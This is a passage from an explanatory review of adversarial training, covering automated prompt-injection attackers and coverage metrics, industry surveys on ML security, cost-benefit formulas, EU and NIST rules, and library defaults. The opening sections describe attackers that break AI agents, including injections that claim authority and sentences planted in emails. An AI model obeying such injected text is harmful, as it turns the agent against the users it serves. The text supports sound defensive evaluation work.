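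*PIPETTE* also ran only one round of attack and training. Its attacker learned against the undefended model, so the training can't have covered weaknesses that appeared only afterwards. Researchers found such weaknesses in KataGo by training new attackers against the finished defender, but nobody has reported doing this for *PIPETTE*. The method from He and colleagues combines a similar novelty reward with checks against the user's request. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, but no outside group has retested it either.

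### Reporting technique coverage

If variety matters, a list of attack success rates leaves out something important about both attackers and defences. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, argue that evaluations should report technique coverage as well. Let $R_c$ be the share of cases in which a model withstands the best attacker who uses only techniques of class $c$. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains all the classes and $\mathcal{T}$ only those that a test includes, then

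$$\min_{c\in\mathcal{T}}R_c\;\ge\;\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}R_c$$

A model that withstands three classes of attack in 95%, 90% and 40% of cases looks 90% robust if the test leaves out the third. An adaptive attacker may not find that weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's Gemini 4 report, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but withstood one restricted to a single technique in only 36%.

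Their own attacker, AutoPI, uses a published catalogue of 34 techniques divided into 132 finer types. It writes an injection for each type and revises the ones that fail. A technique counts as covered if at least one injection that uses it succeeds. Three language-model annotators label the successful injections from the text alone, and at least two must agree on a label.

An attacker can break more scenarios while using fewer techniques. With 529 attempts per scenario on AgentDojo, a version of AutoPI that kept revising a single strong injection broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the version that worked through the catalogue broke 42.9% using 31. Another attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, broke more than 84% using only 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority.

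Coverage has three weaknesses as a measure. AutoPI searches with the same catalogue used to score it, which favours it over attackers that don't. Coverage also grows with the number of successes. AutoPI covered 31 techniques and the next best attacker 22, but when Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes, the figures were 22.9 and 20.4. Finally, coverage depends on the target. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques. Low coverage can therefore mean either a repetitive attacker or a robust model, so evaluations should also list the techniques that the attacker tried without success.

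Damianakis and Psounis intend AutoPI's injections as training data, but they did not train a defender on them, so it is unknown whether the wider range of attacks would produce a more robust model. They propose training some models on AutoPI's attacks and others on those from other attackers, with equal training budgets, and then testing all of them with adaptive attacks kept out of training.

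## What companies outside the leading labs do

Google and OpenAI pay people to attack their models, but interviews and surveys suggest that most other companies building machine learning systems do little to defend them against adversarial examples. None of the main studies measured how many companies use adversarial training. They covered attacks and security in general, so their evidence about adversarial training is mostly indirect.

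### What practitioners know and test

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies leave their models undefended. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. The participants had one to fourteen years of experience. Their work included sales forecasting, speech recognition, military intelligence and product recommendations for a bank.

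Nearly half of them did not know about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. Only one had put any defence in place. The paper lists adversarial retraining among the known defences, but only as background, and does not report who used it.

Most participants in the study tested their models by measuring accuracy and similar scores on ordinary data, and only one had proactively checked a model for weaknesses to attack. Several tried unusual inputs by hand, such as negative numbers, very large numbers or unexpected formats. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could break a new model with any input they liked. In their conference slides, Mink and colleagues call this "manual, ad-hoc adversarial testing".

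Testing by hand can find ordinary bugs and perhaps some simple attacks, but it is unlikely to find the small, coordinated changes that a gradient search finds. It becomes a simple form of adversarial training only if the team adds each failure to the training data with the right answer, as Redwood's team did with its contractors' passages. Mink and colleagues don't describe anyone doing this.

They group the obstacles into three stages. The first is hearing about attacks at all. Employers, clients and most university courses didn't require knowledge of attacks, so people found out about them by chance in podcasts, blogs or research papers. Several found the papers hard to follow and harder to apply. A few saw security as a separate profession.

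The next stage is judging the risk. An attacker can find adversarial examples by sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, as Square Attack does. One participant, whose company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, believed that adversarial examples were possible only if someone broke into the company's internal systems. None of the participants monitored their models for attacks, so they would probably not have noticed one that left overall accuracy unchanged.

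Usually nobody was responsible for the last stage, building a defence, and the people who collected data, trained models and handled security rarely worked together. Projects were also short of time. One participant estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. Another, whose models were used in finance, said that a bank would not give up accuracy and that the security staff would have to adapt. A third thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project.

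Many participants said they would look for a defence in the software libraries they already used. Several suitable toolkits existed, but none of the participants knew of them. Adversarial training is hard for such teams to adopt because small changes in its settings can ruin the result, and data other than images often need a purpose-built attack.

Mink and colleagues set out to identify obstacles, not to measure how common they are. Their study can explain why a company might not train against attacks, but the participants were mostly young men working as freelancers, so it can't be used to estimate what share of companies do.

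### What the surveys counted

The earliest of the larger studies comes from Microsoft. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

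Three of the 25 organisations secured their systems, but the study doesn't report how. At most three were therefore using adversarial training, assuming that every organisation using it counted it as security. None of these surveys gives a more direct figure for adversarial training, and this one comes from a small group in which ten organisations worked in cybersecurity.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, received ten answers, and adversarial examples received only two. The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already safe from attack. Ten organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide robust models.

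In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, and 24 of them (17.3%) reported that someone had got around one of their AI systems. Most of their descriptions were vague or concerned other problems, such as stolen data or hijacked computers. Only three described evasion, meaning inputs that cause a trained model to make mistakes. One was about applicants gaming a job-search system. The other two involved self-driving vehicles misreading images, and those respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

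The survey also asked what each organisation did about security. *Why do so?* (2022), a shorter paper on the same survey, reprints the question. The options were documentation, guidelines, "mitigations", fail-safe plans, human oversight, incident response, security testing and "other". Someone who used adversarial training could have ticked "mitigations", but so could someone who had only restricted access to the model. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations used more of these measures if they had experienced an attack, expected one or had more mature AI projects. The survey therefore links these factors to security work in general and can't isolate adversarial training.

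Practitioners who thought evasion was irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the model's inputs (11 replies), that the attack didn't fit their use of AI (10) or that nobody would bother (7). A later, larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), tested the first reason by asking 271 practitioners what people outside their companies could see and do.

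Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which an attacker needs to run PGD directly on the model. Another 34.6% let outsiders query the model but kept the model private. About 16% of all respondents limited outsiders to fewer than 100 queries, while about 24% allowed more than 1,000 or set no limit. Eight of eleven published attacks that work without seeing inside a model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, so a limit below 100 would stop most of these attacks, while a limit above 1,000 would not.

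These figures measure how exposed the models are, not whether anyone defends them, and they may understate the exposure. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) adapted another organisation's model to their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it to develop attacks that may also work on the adapted one. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others.

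There is little newer evidence. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Respondents with education or work experience in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. That fits what Mink and colleagues heard, but a sample of 12 is too small to show whether companies do more than they did in 2020.

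The older studies are therefore still the baseline, although the industry has changed since they were done. The 2024 survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A company that now buys an agent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually can't retrain it, so it depends on the supplier's adversarial training, even if none of its staff have heard of the method.

### The case for leaving models as they are

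Many companies may be right not to use adversarial training. Attackers want to succeed with the least effort, and they often have an easier option than computing an adversarial example. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument with evidence from companies' own systems. The team included staff from Meta and the antivirus company Norton.

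One of their cases is a commercial detector that looks at images of web pages to find phishing sites, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022, it examined hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 uncertain ones to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these until they found 100 that could be adversarial examples.

The tricks on those pages were simple. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and the attackers had cropped something on 20. None of this requires a gradient, although the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove how any page was made. They looked only at pages where the detector's result was uncertain, so the sample would not have included an attack that made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence.

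A second case, Facebook's defence against spam, shows why a model's own robustness may matter less than it seems. Facebook looks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and the fourth and last layer is a classifier that examines the content of a post. A spammer who fools the classifier may still be caught by another layer, and usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, so it is hard to improve an attack by trial and error.

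Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the argument into a calculation. They separate a model's robustness from the security of the whole system around it, and recommend that most companies work on the second. An ordinary model and a robust one cost a company the same when

$$\underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p}_{\text{ordinary model}}=\underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)}_{\text{robust model}}$$

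Here $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is wrong on attacks no more often than on other inputs.

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z=pA$. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. On CIFAR-10, robust models have averaged 7.6 points less clean accuracy than comparable ordinary ones, so few would meet this threshold. This loss affects customers every day, even if no attack ever comes.

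Raff and colleagues suggest other measures. A company can require a credit card or a verified account before anyone uses a model, which makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. It can replace the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also check a random sample of decisions by hand, which helps it estimate $p$, a value it needs to use the formula.

Raff and colleagues give the example of criminals in China who used stolen photographs and computer-generated video to fool a government tax office's face recognition system, and obtained $77 million. They argue that fingerprints or in-person registration would have been a better remedy than a more robust face recogniser.

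### When evasion is the main threat

The result changes a great deal if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. It also changes if the robust model stops only some attacks, as real ones do. Let $R$ be the share it stops. The two models then cost the same when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{c_n}{c_a}\cdot\frac{z}{R}$$

Suppose adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5 points and stops 70% of attacks. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the training is worthwhile only when more than about one input in 15 is an attack. If the attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about one in 1,400. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude. For instance, a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, but a fraudster will move the money out of reach.

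Their estimate of the training cost also looks too high. They put it at 100 to more than 1,000 times the cost of ordinary training and cite Mądry and colleagues, but the seven-step recipe in that work takes eight gradient computations per update instead of one. Collecting more data or generating valid malware can raise the total much further, but a company with an image classifier shouldn't rule out adversarial training because of their estimate.

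The loss of accuracy is also less certain in some applications than in others. Lucas and colleagues' most robust malware detector caught as much ordinary malware as the undefended one, and Bostani and colleagues' neural networks for Android apps lost about a point or less. A company can measure this loss on its own data before deciding whether to use adversarial training.

Malware, spam, phishing and fraud detectors are the clearest cases for training against attacks, because every serious opponent is trying to evade them. Antivirus makers face a further difficulty because anyone can buy their product and test new malware against it at home, with no limit on attempts and no risk of discovery. Outside researchers found that adding certain harmless strings of text to malware made it look safe to Cylance, an antivirus program. Raff and colleagues concluded that robust machine learning was one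 of the few workable remedies. They also recommend it for high-risk models at banks and governments, and at companies whose models go into other companies' products.

The phishing study supports this too. Blurring a logo to fool a detector is an attack on the model, even if the attacker did no mathematics. A developer could adversarially train against the techniques attackers actually use, without gradients, by automatically blurring, cropping and restyling logos and training on the results with the correct label. The weakness is that attackers may switch to a technique the developer left out.

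The same study describes a contest in which competitors altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners needed only 320 queries, but two people worked on the task over 42 days. A single competitor took 12 days and 608 queries. A criminal with thousands of pages to disguise would probably prefer a blurred logo, but a more determined attacker with one valuable target could spend 12 days on it.

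Few companies look for attacks, so low numbers of reported attacks are weak evidence of safety. For AI agents, the argument that attackers will choose easier routes is a reason for concern, because prompt injection may itself be the easiest attack. Planting a sentence in an email takes little effort and no knowledge of machine learning. A company that buys an agent can compare suppliers' results under adaptive attack and limit what the agent may do.

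### What official texts ask for

The law gives companies little guidance on how robust their models should be. The main legal requirement in Europe is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

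Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require adversarial training. It also doesn't set a perturbation budget, a test attack or a minimum robust accuracy, though it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The developer therefore chooses the test, but under Article 13, the instructions that come with a system must state the level of robustness that the developer tested.

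These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The law also leaves out some of the systems that attackers most want to evade. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but explicitly excludes the detection of financial fraud, and it doesn't mention spam filters or antivirus software. Companies that make these systems have a commercial reason to resist evasion, but usually no duty to do so under Article 15.

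NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which is voluntary guidance, lists adversarial training as one of three defences against evasion that have proved resilient. The others are randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which proves that no change within a stated limit alters the answer. The taxonomy warns that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. It does not recommend a particular recipe or pass mark.

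Technical standards are more detailed about procedure. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard, explains how to choose and use formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust, but leaves the developer to decide which input changes the proof should cover. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for AI security, requires developers to test their models before release, but again sets no common attack strength or score. Two companies could therefore follow either standard and make very different claims about robustness.

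No single limit on how much an attack can change an input would suit every product, because a limit of 8/255 per colour value makes sense only for images, not for a loan application or an email. A rule could still require every developer to publish the attack, the limit used, the number of attempts and the undefended model's result. Without these, a customer can't compare two products that both claim to be robust.

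### What the software libraries assume

When laws and standards don't specify numbers, a developer may use a software library's defaults. The table compares four free libraries that many researchers use to attack image classifiers. It covers their versions of PGD with a per-pixel limit, as well as two training tools from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

| Library and tool | Default budget | Default steps | Share of training inputs attacked |
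|---|---|---|---|
| ART, PGD attack | 0.3 | 100 | not a training tool |
| ART, general adversarial trainer | set by the chosen attack | set by the chosen attack | half |
| ART, trainer for Mądry and colleagues' recipe | 8 | 7 | all |
| Torchattacks, PGD attack | 8/255 | 10 | not a training tool |
| Foolbox, PGD attack | none, developer must choose | 40 | not a training tool |
| CleverHans 4, PGD attack | none, developer must choose | none, developer must choose | not a training tool |

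The two numerical budgets in ART are for different pixel scales. The budget of 0.3 makes sense if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Mądry and colleagues used it for handwritten digits. For colour photographs on that scale, it is almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. The budget of 8 is for pixel values from 0 to 255.

Mixing up pixel scales can make adversarial training useless. If a developer's images run from 0 to 1 and the attack budget is 8, the attack can replace any picture with any other, which makes the original label meaningless. If the images run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 0.3, the attack can't change a colour by even one level, so the training is almost the same as ordinary training. Neither mistake necessarily produces an error message.

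ART's general trainer attacks half of each batch, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did, while the other trainer attacks every image. A developer who switches between them changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy, perhaps unintentionally.

Foolbox and CleverHans avoid the problem of scale by requiring the developer to choose a budget. That is safer for someone who understands the choice, but it doesn't help the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed, who wanted a defence that worked as soon as they installed it. The defaults are even less useful for other kinds of data. In a table of loan applications, a change of 0.3 could be 30 pence of income or 30% of the range of a credit score scaled from 0 to 1.
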